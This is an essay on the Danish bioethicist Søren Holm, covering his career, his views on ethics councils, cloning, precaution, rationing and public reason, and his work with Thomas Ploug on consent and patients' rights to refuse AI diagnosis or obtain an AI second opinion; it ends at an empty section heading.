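# Søren Holm: physician, philosopher and bioethicist

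## Training, university posts, journals and ethics councils

Søren Holm, born in 1963, is a Danish physician and philosopher who works in bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine, health care and the life sciences. He is professor of bioethics at the University of Manchester and part-time professor of medical ethics at the University of Oslo. He edited bioethics journals for eighteen years and sat on ethics councils in Denmark and Britain. Since 2019 he has argued, mostly with the Danish philosopher Thomas Ploug, that patients need specific rights when artificial intelligence helps diagnose or treat them.

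Much of this work concerns informed consent, a patient's or research participant's agreement, given freely after hearing what matters to the choice. A surgeon who proposes a hip replacement has to explain what the operation involves, what can go wrong and what will probably happen without it, and has to accept a refusal. The usual justification is respect for autonomy, the duty to let competent people decide for themselves. Bioethicists disagree about how much this duty requires. On a minimal reading, the surgeon only has to avoid deceiving the patient or operating against the patient's will. On a fuller reading, the surgeon also has to help the patient decide, which might mean explaining everything again or waiting until the painkillers wear off.

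### Degrees and a thesis on how clinicians reason

Holm earned degrees in medicine and in philosophy and religious studies at the University of Copenhagen. According to his biography at the University of Manchester, he also has a master's degree in health care ethics and law from Manchester, a diploma in health economics from the Danish Hospital Institute, and two doctorates from Copenhagen, a PhD and a "higher Danish doctorate".

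The higher doctorate in medicine, the dr.med. (*doctor medicinae*), has no close equivalent in most countries. Candidates earn it by defending a dissertation, often years after a PhD. A typical case in the University of Copenhagen's list *Doctoral degrees 2012-2019* is Shoaib Afzal, a physician who already had a PhD. He defended a dissertation on vitamin D, disease and mortality on 17 January 2019 and received the dr.med. on 30 January. Holm had both a PhD and a dr.med. by 2007, when Kappel and Lykkeskov's *Etik i tiden*, the Danish Council of Ethics' anniversary book, listed them after his name.

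His best-known early work is a 1996 Copenhagen thesis, *Ethical problems in clinical practice*, for which he interviewed doctors and nurses and tried to describe how they reason about moral problems in their work. Holm called their approach *beskyttende ansvarlighed*, "protective responsibility". The Swedish physician Reet Arnman (1999) summarized the thesis in a medical journal article, *Etiska vardagsfrågor för kliniskt verksamma*. According to Arnman, the clinicians did not reason like utilitarians, who judge an act by its benefits and harms, or from pure principles of duty. Arnman, who calls the work a PhD thesis, added that reading it from cover to cover takes strong interest and preferably some knowledge of continental philosophy.

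Manchester University Press published the study in 1997 as Holm's *Ethical problems in clinical practice*. According to the summary on PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, interviews can reveal how people reason about ethics, and the results matter for normative ethics, the question of how clinicians ought to act. The second claim is harder to defend, because a way of reasoning can be common among nurses without being good. For example, protective responsibility can conflict with letting the patient decide, and interviews cannot settle which should take priority. They can, however, show a philosopher where a theory does not match how the people meant to use it think. Holm continued to study people's views, using surveys throughout his later work on consent and AI.

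The only available record of Holm's supervisors is the Neurotree entry *Soren Holm, PhD*, which lists the physicians Povl Riis and Henrik Wulff for 1992 to 1996. This is weak evidence, because Neurotree is a directory that users edit themselves. The names are plausible, though, since Riis was a central figure in Denmark's research ethics committees, which have vetted experiments on human beings since 1980.

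### From Copenhagen to Manchester, Oslo and Cardiff

Holm presented the thesis at the Copenhagen health faculty's department for the philosophy of medical science, then spent a first period at Manchester. In 1999 he took up the Oslo chair, which he has kept alongside every later job. His title there is Professor II, the Norwegian term for a part-time professor whose main post is usually elsewhere. The publication list on the University of Oslo's page *Søren Holm* includes a decade of surveys, mostly with Bjørn Hofmann, on how doctoral students in medicine think and behave regarding research misconduct. According to the title of a ten-year follow-up in Norway, published in 2023, attitudes and behaviour are "difficult to alter".

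Holm's main post was in Wales for part of the 2000s. He sat on the editorial board of the journal *Genomics, Society and Policy*, whose January 2006 page *Søren Holm* lists him as Professorial Fellow in Bioethics at Cardiff Law School. He was still at Cardiff in 2007. By April 2011 he was back in Manchester, at the law school's Centre for Social Ethics and Policy, the address given in his paper *Classification and normativity* (2011).

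One biography, from the Faraday Institute, a Cambridge institute for science and religion, places Holm's second chair, in medical ethics, at Copenhagen. This is almost certainly a mistake for Oslo. The rest of the text matches Manchester's biography nearly word for word, and that version has Oslo. Oslo's own staff page lists him, and his author page at the Norwegian publisher Cappelen Damm also names both Manchester and Oslo. None of these three sources mentions a chair at Copenhagen.

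Holm is a common name in Danish philosophy, so Søren Holm is easily confused with others. TrustMind's page *Sune Holm* introduces Sune Holm as an associate professor at Copenhagen. He works on bioethics and the ethics of AI, and takes part in projects on AI in health care. An earlier Søren Holm wrote on philosophy and religion and died in 1971. LibraryThing's page *Søren Holm (1901–1971)* credits this earlier Holm with *Ethical Problems in Clinical Practice*, although the book came out 26 years after his death.

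### Two journals

The editor of a bioethics journal decides which manuscripts to send to reviewers, which to publish after review, and whom to invite to write. Decisions about format also shape the debate, because they can determine who gets room to develop an argument at length and who gets a short reply. When a new team took over the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2011, for instance, it created a feature article of up to 7,000 words for every second issue. The editors would normally commission the article, hold unsolicited proposals to a higher standard, and print two or three commentaries after it.

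The outgoing editors were Holm and the philosopher John Harris, who also wrote papers together. They had taken over in 2004. In their first editorial, *The old order changeth yielding place to new*, Holm and Harris (2004) called the journal one of the best in the world and said they thought it was the best. Their evidence was its impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles and was the highest in bioethics, applied philosophy and medical ethics. They credited their predecessor, Julian Savulescu, and the two editors before him, Raanan Gillon and Alastair Campbell. They also brought in new colleagues, including Richard Ashcroft and Nikola Biller-Andorno, who were both deputy editors by 2007.

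*JME Mach X* (2011), their successors' editorial, praised the pair for making the Journal of Medical Ethics "a top, thoroughly international" journal. This is weak evidence, because new editors tend to be polite about their predecessors. The journal's 2007 masthead does give some support to "international", since it lists editorial board members from Japan, Turkey, Norway and the Czech Republic.

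The year he left, Holm became editor in chief of *Clinical Ethics*, and he stayed until 2022. That August the journal ran an editorial titled *A new era for Clinical Ethics* (2022). Holm has also been president of the European Society for the Philosophy of Medicine and Health Care and of the International Association of Bioethics, and he edits book series for Oxford University Press and Springer.

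### Two ethics councils

A national ethics council is a standing body that advises politicians on moral questions in medicine and biology but makes no laws. In May 1987 the Danish parliament, the Folketing, voted to set one up, which put Denmark among the first countries to have one. The immediate cause was in vitro fertilisation. In the anniversary book edited by Kappel and Lykkeskov, the former minister Ester Larsen recalls that fertility doctors had started offering it to childless people without asking anybody. The political parties had formed around other disagreements and had no settled position on embryos, so they wanted outside advice.

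The council has 17 members, both experts and laypeople. A parliamentary committee picks nine and the government picks the others. The council advises parliament, ministers and public authorities, and has a legal duty to inform the public and encourage debate. In 2004 parliament extended the council's field beyond medicine to biotechnology that affects nature, the environment and food. Ole Hartling, who chaired the council in 2007, wrote that its job was to analyse dilemmas and set them out, and that anyone who had expected it to lay down what is right would have been disappointed.

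Holm was a member from 1994 to 1999, and the council published a report on assisted reproduction in 1995. From 2006 to 2012 he sat on its British counterpart, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. Members help choose topics, review projects at key stages and adopt the final reports, according to the Nuffield Council's page *Council members*. He also joined its working party on emerging biotechnologies, which argued in its 2012 report that nobody can predict well where such technologies will lead, and that governments should therefore decide about them through open public reasoning and rely less on forecasts of economic benefit.

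By 2007 Holm had inside experience of an ethics council in both countries, and he wrote an essay for the anniversary book on why such councils differ so much across Europe. Denmark's is unusually free. No minister has a right to read its reports before publication, change them or attend its meetings, whereas in Austria the chancellor appoints the members and may attend. Sweden's council consists of politicians and experts, while Germany's had only experts. In Ireland the national academy chooses the members, and in Britain candidates respond to an advertisement.

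It would be natural to think that the councils differ because they do different jobs. Holm's answer is that at bottom they do the same ones. All of them let politicians park a controversy, in the hope that tempers will have cooled, or that somebody else will be health minister, by the time the report is ready. They give a society somewhere to talk through the risks of a new technology. And they add a place for real argument, where nobody has to stick to a position fixed beforehand, to political systems that otherwise run on elected representation. (The legal scholar Mette Hartlev, in the same book, describes one more effect. The time that the council and parliament spend on a technology makes it look well considered, so that the council does more to legitimise biotechnology than to hold it back.)

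Holm argues that national culture doesn't explain the differences between ethics councils either, because the Nordic countries supposedly share a culture and their councils still differ. He proposes a narrower explanation, which he calls council culture. Each country has habits about what an official committee looks like, and a new committee copies them unless there is a special reason not to. British councils nearly always reach consensus and Danish ones seldom do, which looks like a difference in national character but developed over decades from how each country is governed. In Britain a single party usually governs, so a council member who wants any influence before the next election does well to accept a compromise that this party might adopt. Danish governments are usually minority coalitions, so a member who fails to persuade one party can try another and has less reason to compromise.

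The explanation is appealing but rests mainly on a contrast between two countries. If it is right, a long run of coalition governments in London should weaken the British habit, but the single coalition of 2010 to 2015 was too short to test this. The explanation also fits the Nuffield Council poorly, because a charitable foundation set it up and it has no government client, unlike a ministry's own committee.

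Holm concluded from the comparison that a council that met the philosophers' ideal of free deliberation would probably have less influence than one that deliberates less or hides its disagreements from the public. People often judge a council by whether politicians follow its advice, and politicians find it easiest to follow a single concrete recommendation, which open debate that includes every serious view rarely produces. Holm thought real consensus was unlikely on the moral status of embryos or on what people may do with their own bodies, so a council that takes a single position on such questions must be presenting a compromise.

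## Positions in bioethics before AI

Holm doubts consensus on ethics councils, and he is similarly sceptical of general rules in several of his philosophical papers. He argues that rules others find attractive, from American bioethics, environmental policy, health economics and political philosophy, fail in practice. A 1998 paper on human cloning instead defends a restriction. The latest papers are from 2024 and 2025, when Holm was already writing about AI, but they concern an older dispute over religion in public debate.

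### American principles in Danish hospitals

The best-known framework in bioethics comes from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook that the Americans Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979. Its four principles are respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (do not harm people), beneficence (prevent harm and help people) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). None always overrides the others, so a doctor who wants to isolate an infectious patient against the patient's will has to balance autonomy against the risk to others. The principles are also very general, so users have to specify them by adding detail about who owes what to whom. Beauchamp and Childress say they take the principles from the common morality, the norms that everyone committed to morality shares.

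In *Not just autonomy* (1995), Holm objected that Beauchamp and Childress had really started from American common morality in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. He thought this had left beneficence and justice underdeveloped, and that the book's methods for specifying and balancing principles were inadequate. A Danish reader, used to tax-funded hospitals and to regarding treatment as something citizens owe each other, might think a principle of justice ought to include a good deal about what patients can claim. Beauchamp and Childress discuss particular questions, such as whom researchers may recruit, but they have no general theory of justice, as Beauchamp acknowledged in *A Defense of Universal Principles and Common Morality in Biomedical Ethics* (2016).

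Holm wanted to keep the principles. He found it plausible that all four point to important parts of morality everywhere, but that their content and strength vary from place to place, so that "beneficence USA" differs from "beneficence Denmark". He objected that Beauchamp and Childress had filled in the content without warning readers that it holds only for the United States.

In his 2016 text, a lecture for Aarhus University in Denmark, Beauchamp replied to Holm by name. He said that he and Childress already hold the view Holm finds plausible, that the basic principles are universal and different countries specify them differently. If Holm means only that, Beauchamp argued, he is not criticising anything. If Holm means that each culture has its own basic principles, then there are no human rights either, because a right that holds only in one region is not a human right. Beauchamp added that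 if the book does get some principles wrong, that is a flaw in the book and not evidence against universal morality.

This works against a relativist, but Holm's main objection was the narrower one that American content had entered supposedly universal principles, and settling how much requires going through the book. Danish researchers later interviewed twelve oncologists and molecular biologists and found all four principles in their thinking, which supports Beauchamp on how far the principles reach but doesn't show that Danes give them the same content or weight. Holm's own interviews with doctors and nurses, for *Ethical problems in clinical practice*, slightly support his objection. The "protective responsibility" he found sounds closer to beneficence than to respect for autonomy, so a framework with a thin account of beneficence would miss much of how they think.

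### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, is a rule for dealing with risks that scientists have not yet confirmed. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, for instance, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not postpone cost-effective measures for lack of scientific certainty. People later applied the principle to genetically modified food and medicine. In July 1999 Holm and John Harris, later his co-editor, attacked it in a letter to *Nature* titled "Precautionary principle stifles discovery".

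The rule Harris and Holm attacked, which spiked's *Taking the debate to Europe* (2004) reprints in part, applies when an activity might do "serious or irreversible harm" to people's health or the environment. Regulators must then prevent the possibility of harm, even without proof that the activity would cause it. In a longer 2002 paper, they added that this duty holds even when the harm is unlikely.

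In their 2002 paper, Harris and Holm argued that nobody could make rational decisions by following the precautionary principle. Uncertainty about genetically modified plants, for example, was greatest before anyone had produced one, when there were theoretical models of harm but no data. The principle would have required researchers to stop there, so they could never have gathered the data to show whether the risk was real. Harris and Holm also rejected a version of the principle that gives signs of harm more weight than signs of safety, because the weight of evidence should depend on how good it is, not on which way it points. They also described a "paradox of precaution": delaying a new drug can kill patients whom the drug would have saved, and since that is a serious harm, the principle seems to forbid its own use.

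Defenders of the precautionary principle can answer that Harris and Holm chose a version that is easy to refute. The Rio Declaration's wording removes one excuse for doing nothing and leaves regulators free to consider costs. Harris and Holm dropped "cost-effective", required complete prevention, and still called their version fairly weak. A regulator can make precaution stricter or looser by changing how serious the harm must be, how much evidence is needed before it acts, and how drastic the action is. With modified plants, it could require buffer zones around commercial fields but still let researchers collect data through laboratory work and small trials, where less can go wrong.

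This answer mostly succeeds. The attack is still a good argument against strict versions of the principle, which some people do hold. In the 1998 Wingspread statement, participants at a conference on the principle put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. If proof of safety means anything close to certainty, few new technologies could meet that burden. A critic might add that a version that weighs the harms of delay is just ordinary risk assessment. But even a weak version rules out the argument, which companies do make, that regulators should wait until the science is settled.

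Some supporters go further and deny that precaution slows science down. The Danish scientist Poul Harremoës told reporters that it could stimulate innovation and better research, according to Times Higher Education's *Can the precautionary principle boost science and innovation?* (2002). Opponents of the principle also used Holm and Harris's wording. In 2004 the pathologist Colin Berry quoted it while leading a discussion in Stockholm on whether precaution harms scientific inquiry, and credited the two critics with spelling out the principle's central tenet, as spiked reported.

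### The life of a clone

In February 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people thought that nobody should ever clone a human being, and only a small minority thought that research towards human cloning was permissible or even a duty.

Harris was on the permissive side of the cloning debate. That side argues mainly from procreative liberty, the freedom to decide whether and how to have children. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cloning may be the only way for some people to have a genetically related child, so a ban interferes with their choice. For Harris, those who want a ban have to point to a serious harm. Being a genetic copy isn't one, since identical twins are genetic copies too.

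In *A Life in the Shadow* (1998), a three-page article, Holm granted the point about twins and accepted that a clone would grow up in a different environment and become a different person. He worried about how other people would treat the clone, who is in effect the much younger twin of someone whose life is well under way or over. Many people wrongly believe that genes largely fix what a person becomes, so they would look at the older twin's life and think they knew how the clone should live. If a couple cloned a concert pianist, for example, they might give the girl piano lessons at four and think she was wasting her talent if she preferred football. She would have less freedom than other children to work out a life of her own, and Holm took this to be a reason not to clone.

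The argument depends on people believing in genetic determinism, whether or not it is true, so it would no longer apply if they stopped believing it. Someone with Harris's views can reply that this makes other people's mistake a reason for restricting parents. Children of mixed marriages have often met prejudice, and the right response was to fight the prejudice, not to stop the marriages. Holm's case is somewhat different because the false expectation may be the parents' own motive for cloning, as with a couple who choose a pianist's cells, probably because they want a child who will be a pianist.

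Harris's side has a harder objection, the non-identity problem. Without cloning, this particular girl would not exist, so if her life is worth living despite the expectations, it is hard to say that cloning made her worse off. Holm could answer that parents who can have another child, with a more open future, have a reason to do that instead. This answer is weakest for couples who have no other way to have a genetically related child, for whom procreative liberty matters most. The argument can support about as much as the article's subtitle, "One Reason Why We Should Not Clone Humans", but probably not a ban.

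### Rationing without a formula

A public health service cannot pay for every treatment that would help somebody. In his 1998 *BMJ* paper *Goodbye to the simple solutions*, Holm divided the Scandinavian debate about this problem into two phases.

In the first phase, experts looked for a complete and consistent set of rules for ranking any service against any other. A decision was legitimate if it followed from the rules. One proposed measure was the QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less, so that officials can compare how much health different treatments produce. Norway relied more on the severity of disease. Its 1987 commission also named equality, waiting time and cost-effectiveness as relevant, according to *Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion*. The resulting system had five priority levels. Patients who would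 suffer catastrophic or very serious long-term consequences without treatment had a legal right to receive it within six months, if Norway offered it.

The system had many failings. Doctors interpreted severity differently, and some redescribed a patient's condition to move the patient up the list. Vocal patient groups bypassed the rules by pressuring politicians.

Holm thought better information would not solve this, because the deeper problem was conceptual. A health service is meant to improve health, but also to treat disease, meet needs, reduce inequality and give people a sense of security. A formula that maximises something needs either a single goal or a principled way to trade several goals against each other, and he saw neither. Severity alone has the same problem, because it covers the risk of death, lasting disability, present pain, urgency and whether treatment is possible. There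 is no obvious way to rank agonising but harmless kidney stones against a painless disease that will kill in ten years.

In the second phase, attention moved to how officials decide. If no rule can make a decision legitimate, perhaps an open and accountable procedure can. The Danish Council of Ethics took this approach in a 1996 report, while Holm was a member. The council found that allocation was piecemeal, lacked long-term planning and was hard for the public to follow. It also found that vocal or interesting patient groups got more than their fair share, while psychiatric patients went without decent care. A 1997 Norwegian report proposed that working groups in each medical specialty rank the conditions they treat and send recommendations to the government, with everyone involved required to state their reasons. Norway had not yet tried this when Holm wrote.

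Holm argued that rationing should be debated publicly, because without debate it still happens but the public has no control over it. In a companion article, the American psychiatrist James Sabin set out the case for keeping rationing quiet, although he rejected it. Openness can be divisive, because it means telling identifiable people that they will not get something that could help them, and sick patients want a devoted doctor, not a cost analyst. Sabin answered that the internet would soon make secrecy impossible, which is more a prediction than a moral argument. He also gave the example of his own health plan, which expanded care for its sickest psychiatric patients by charging the others a fee after their eighth appointment. Although nobody liked the fee, Sabin reported that almost nobody called it unfair.

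A more serious objection is that procedure alone is not enough to set priorities. When the Danish council wrote that some patients got more than their "fair share", it needed some idea of a fair share that did not depend on the procedure. In a 2008 *BMJ* article, the Norwegian physician Ole Norheim agreed that there are no simple solutions but held that there are principles to guide fair priority setting. Holm's summary of the second phase, that there is "no principled way of making priority decisions", therefore goes too far. His argument shows that principles do not provide a formula, but they can still rule out some decisions, such as leaving psychiatric patients untreated because they complain less.

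### Religion and public reason

Disagreements about abortion or assisted dying can reflect different worldviews. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that free societies will always contain incompatible worldviews, and that this creates a problem for laws, which apply to everyone. His solution, public reason, was that when people argue publicly about such laws, vote on them or decide as officials, they should use reasons that other citizens can accept without sharing their worldview. "Assisted dying will put pressure on frail patients" is a plausible public reason, while "only God may end a life" is not. Rawls limited the requirement to constitutional essentials and basic justice, and exempted private reflection and discussion within churches and universities.

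In *Public Reason Requirements in Bioethical Discourse* (2024), Holm distinguished two ways in which bioethicists use the idea of public reason. One, which he calls orthodox, applies it only to public policy. He accepts this use if Rawls's general argument is sound and people apply the requirement evenly, but doing so evenly is difficult. A test that excludes every reason drawn from a worldview excludes Marxist, libertarian and utilitarian arguments along with religious ones. A ban on metaphysics would exclude even more, since philosophers disagree about what a cause is. If a reason only has to be understandable to others, almost every reason passes.

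Holm suspects that bioethicists mainly use the requirement against religion, though he admits that this is an empirical question and does not try to settle it. One of his examples in *Policing the borders of bioethics* (2025) is a 2018 editorial in which Udo Schüklenk announced that the journal *Developing World Bioethics* would limit exclusively religious contributions. In another, a writer conceded in a footnote that utilitarian and Kantian considerations are sectarian too, then put the difficulty aside for simplicity. Holm calls this kind of thing "essentially hypocritical". He also thinks it is bad tactics, because in a country where many voters are religious, a bioethicist who never reads Catholic or Islamic arguments will be poor at answering them.

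The second use, which Holm calls expansive, extends the requirement to individuals. Some bioethicists argue that a doctor who refuses on grounds of conscience to take part in euthanasia must have public reasons for refusing. Holm replies that this confuses justifying a law with acting under it. Whether the law should let doctors refuse is a matter of policy and calls for public reasons. Once the law allows it, a doctor only has to be sincere and stay within the law's limits. Holm thinks it would be perverse to let pacifists refuse military service and then ask a Quaker for a non-religious explanation. He also compares the doctor to someone walking on private land that the law has opened to the public. The walker may be going to a holy spring, and the landowner has no right to demand a better reason.

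The comparison with the walker is too simple, because a stroll barely affects the landowner, while a doctor's refusal may leave a patient searching for someone else. But Holm's distinction still helps. The burden on patients is a good reason to narrow the right to refuse, or to make doctors refer patients elsewhere, but it doesn't justify treating religious objectors worse than Kantian ones, since the burden is the same in both cases.

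Other bioethicists expect more from public reason. In *Public reason, bioethics, and public policy*, Leonard Fleck argues that it can narrow disputes over controversial treatments even where it cannot end them. In *The Reasonable Content of Conscience in Public Bioethics* (2024), Abram Brummett and Jason Eberl defend it against critics who think it has too little moral content to settle anything. Neither defence solves the problem of applying public reason evenly, and Fleck accepts that secular moral theories face the same limits as religious ones in debates over specific legislation.

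Holm would instead let people speak from their actual beliefs first, then help them look for reasons that others could share. Often they will reach what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a principle without agreeing on why it is right. Holm's example is the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress. He still thinks that policies on basic justice and state coercion need public reasons in the end, so his approach does not let a religious majority write its scripture into law.

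## From consent to a patient's right to refuse AI

Holm came to medical AI from the study of informed consent. At the end of his 2024 Basel lecture, *AI in medicine*, he credited most of his thinking and research on AI to his collaboration with Thomas Ploug, a professor at Aalborg University. By then the two had been writing together for more than a decade, at first about how people agree to the use of their health data. For example, *Pharmaceutical information systems and possible implementations of informed consent* (Ploug and Holm, 2012) compared how different ways of building consent into Denmark's nationwide system for information on medicines would affect patients' autonomy and control.

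### Consent as a habit

A year later, in *Informed consent and routinisation*, Ploug and Holm (2013) described routinisation, a problem that can affect almost any consent procedure. People consent out of habit, without reflection, because requests come too often or because they want what consent gives them, such as access to a website. Their large survey found evidence of routinisation in several kinds of online interaction, including some in which people hand over health information. The strength of the habit varied with the kind of information.

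Internet habits are weak evidence about hospitals, since someone who clicks through a website's terms may still listen carefully to a surgeon. But if routinisation spreads to hospitals, it is a serious problem. Consent is supposed to let patients protect themselves, and a patient who agrees automatically gets no protection, even though the signed form looks the same.

If every research team has to ask every patient for consent to use stored health data, some valuable studies become impractical, and patients may get so many requests that they stop reading them. If hospitals ask once for consent to all future research, patients lose control over how their data are used later. In a 2015 *BMJ* paper, Ploug and Holm proposed meta consent, in which people choose in advance how researchers should ask them about different uses of their health data.

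Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, describe four options. Specific consent means a separate request for each project, broad consent covers a category of research, blanket consent covers all research, and blanket refusal rules it out. Suppose a woman with diabetes chooses blanket consent for her hospital record, specific consent for her blood samples and blanket refusal for commercial research. A university team can then study her record without contacting her. If it also wants to analyse her blood, she gets a message about that project and decides whether to allow it. A drug company cannot use her record or her samples. She can change these choices at any time, and the system periodically reminds her to review them.

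Ploug and Holm tested the idea with a smartphone app in May 2016. They invited 1,000 Danes, of whom 221 completed it. About three quarters or more found each part easy to understand, and 89% thought it important that Danes get such choices. While 62% wanted to be asked about every private commercial project, only 30% wanted this for every public one. Few refused outright, even for commercial research (4%).

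The respondents were somewhat better educated than the average Dane, and Ploug and Holm note that future tests should measure understanding objectively as well as ask people whether they understood. The timings also leave some doubt, because the typical user spent about 39 seconds on the page about types of data and 30 seconds on the one about types of research. That may be enough for someone with firm views, but it could also mean that people were tapping through out of habit.

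The main critic of meta consent is the philosopher Neil Manson. In *The biobank consent debate*, Manson (2018) argued that biobanks, which store biological samples for research, have no duty to offer it. Participants might like to design their own consent, but that doesn't oblige a biobank to let them, just as it needn't give them a free laptop because they would like one. Meta consent would also be costly. Any participant could switch to specific consent at any time, so the biobank would have to be able to contact all of them and track each person's settings without mistakes. Manson also denied that respect for autonomy requires meta consent. If you ask to borrow my camera for a long trip and warn me that I won't be able to reach you, I can say no, but you haven't wronged me by offering only those terms.

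In a reply with almost the same title, Ploug and Holm (2019) said that Manson's account of the costs was incomplete and that his analogy misrepresented how biobank research works. Manson answered in *The case against meta-consent* (2019) that meta consent is permissible but burdensome, and that it is not wrong to leave it out. Ploug and Holm then argued, in *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research*, that broad consent goes out of date as methods, purposes and governance change, and that a national consent platform would avoid the costs Manson described.

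A national platform moves much of the cost from biobanks to the state. That may be cheap in Denmark, where people already have a personal identification number and an official electronic mailbox, and expensive elsewhere. Manson is probably right that a biobank may offer volunteers fixed terms, since they can decline to take part. But the case for meta consent is strongest for hospital records, which patients cannot easily avoid having and which Manson explicitly set aside.

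### AI decision support and opacity

Ploug and Holm directly link routinisation to AI, arguing that patients may accept AI to get better care, much as people consent to get something that requires their consent. They also treat informed consent as a model for new patient rights because it too obliges someone else to provide information and a choice. They don't invoke meta consent in this argument, although both reflect a similar wish to let people set their own terms.

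Most of their work on AI concerns decision support, in which an AI system suggests a diagnosis or treatment to a health professional, who makes the decision. For example, a radiologist might look at a chest X-ray on which software has marked a possible tumour, then decide whether to order a scan. Many such systems are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow in detail how they get from input to output. Developers typically train the software on thousands of labelled images, and the training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the answers mostly match the labels. Even an engineer who inspects every number may be unable to say why the software marked a particular shadow.

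Ploug and Holm contrast this with a doctor, who compares possible explanations of the symptoms and can state the steps. They point out that even "I have seen many patients with symptoms like yours and they all had X" gives the patient a reason. This description is a little generous to doctors, since an experienced radiologist may recognise a tumour first and work out the reasons afterwards, but the patient can still ask for those reasons.

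### The right to refuse

In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2019), Ploug and Holm gave three arguments that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning and have a physician do both. The right they proposed does not cover all equipment that contains AI.

One argument concerns the physician's part in forming patients' preferences. A man with early prostate cancer may not know how he weighs a risk of incontinence against years of worry until he has talked it through with someone. Holm made the related point in Basel that AI advice usually assumes a fixed ranking of interests, so a system that recommends surgery because it maximises survival is applying a ranking that the patient should have chosen. The argument is strong against AI that replaces the conversation. It is weaker against decision support, where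 the doctor still talks with the patient, unless the doctor only passes on the options that the software ranks highly.

Another argument is that AI systems can be biased as well as opaque. Ploug and Holm later cite a widely used health-care algorithm that helped select patients for extra care. Correcting its racial bias would have raised the share of Black patients in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. Opacity makes it hard for a patient to tell whether such a system is wrong about people like her. But doctors can be biased too, and nobody can inspect or correct their judgement as systematically as software. So this argument supports refusal mainly for patients who have some reason to trust their doctor more than the AI.

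The remaining argument is political. A patient might believe that AI would diagnose her well and still refuse it, because she fears that doctors will lose their skills or that a few companies will control medicine. Ploug and Holm later wrote that the right protects citizens as political actors, provided that their concerns are rational and meet the requirements of public reason.

Iñigo de Miguel Beriain, a Spanish scholar of law and bioethics, replied in the same journal in 2020. He accepted the right but rejected this condition of rationality, because to apply it a hospital would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. Doctors generally respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood without examining the theology. He preferred to base the right on social pluralism or individual autonomy. Holm's later work supports him here, since Holm argued in 2024 that people who use a legal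 right to conscientious objection do not owe anyone a public reason.

De Miguel Beriain also set three limits. The right should give way if honoring it would make a physician cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment, cost too much, or deprive other patients of adequate care. These limits matter more in practice than the dispute about grounds. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, distinguish between a patient who wants to keep AI away from her data and one who wants the hospital to run a second, AI-free service. They consider the first patient's claim stronger and deny that refusal obliges a hospital to maintain a full parallel pathway. But Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, points out that a right to refuse means little unless the patient has a clinically reasonable alternative.

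In his Basel lecture, Holm draws a distinction that helps with this problem. Liberty is the range of options available to a person, and autonomy is the freedom to choose among them. A hospital that offers no "human only" care removes an option, so it restricts liberty. A hospital that gives patients an unexplained AI recommendation may leave their options untouched, but they choose with less information. Holm thinks they can still choose autonomously, but less well. Better explanations could give patients the information they lack, but wouldn't restore the option of human-only care. But the complaint about liberty is easier to rebut on grounds of cost, since no health service can offer every option that somebody wants.

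Under British law, patients can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. But according to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, it is less clear whether they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse a sample already taken from them.

### A second opinion from another AI

Refusing AI may also be a poor way for patients to protect themselves. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) gave three reasons why refusal and informed consent work poorly. Both let a patient avoid the consequences of an inaccurate or biased diagnosis but not correct the diagnosis. Both make her give up the benefits of AI along with the risks. And as those benefits grow, she is more likely to give up the protection to get them, a point for which Ploug and Holm cite their studies of routinisation.

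A right to a second opinion would let her keep the benefits and check the result. The first reason is somewhat overstated, though, because a second opinion corrects one patient's diagnosis but leaves the biased system in use for the next.

Doctors make mistakes too, so Ploug and Holm had to explain why patients need a special right to refuse AI. A patient can ask a doctor to think again, and the doctor may notice the error. A "locked" AI model, one that no longer changes, always gives the same answer to the same data. The doctor who is supposed to check the software may also rely on it too much (automation bias) or gradually lose the skills needed to disagree with it.

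Ploug and Holm think another AI, rather than a physician, might give the second opinion. If AI comes to outperform doctors, and doctors increasingly follow it, an independent system could be the better check. It would probably also take less of the doctors' time. They suggest that patients might at first choose between an AI and a physician, and that whether to keep both options could be decided later from evidence on performance, trust and cost.

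The other system would have to be substantially independent of the first, and Ploug and Holm leave open what that requires. Two products from different companies would not be independent enough if both were trained on the same biased hospital records, because they could make the same mistakes.

The duty to provide the second opinion would fall mainly on the health care system. Where patients already get second opinions from doctors free or at little cost, Ploug and Holm would extend this to AI. Elsewhere, whoever pays would need criteria for when to cover one, such as how important the decision is and how likely the AI is to be wrong. Emergencies need a different arrangement, because patients can currently seek second opinions only when there is time. Automation bias is more likely under time pressure, so the right would matter in some cases where no second specialist could arrive soon enough.

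Ploug and Holm even defend a right to be offered AI diagnosis that no physician can explain, if it is likely to produce a better outcome. In 2023 this right mainly concerned future systems, because they took AI to be generally on a par with physicians in fields such as medical imaging and better in only a few cases.

That premise is now dated, at least for breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance.

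The trial suggests that a woman who insisted on only human readers in such a programme would have a lower chance of having a cancer found early. Ploug and Holm expected patients to stop accepting that trade. The trial also slightly supports their view that a second opinion need not come from a doctor, because the women in the comparison group already had two human readers. But the radiologists in the AI group worked with the software, so its opinion was not an independent check on theirs. Screening also still missed about one cancer in five, so patients still have a reason to want an independent second opinion.

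### Rights or risk categories

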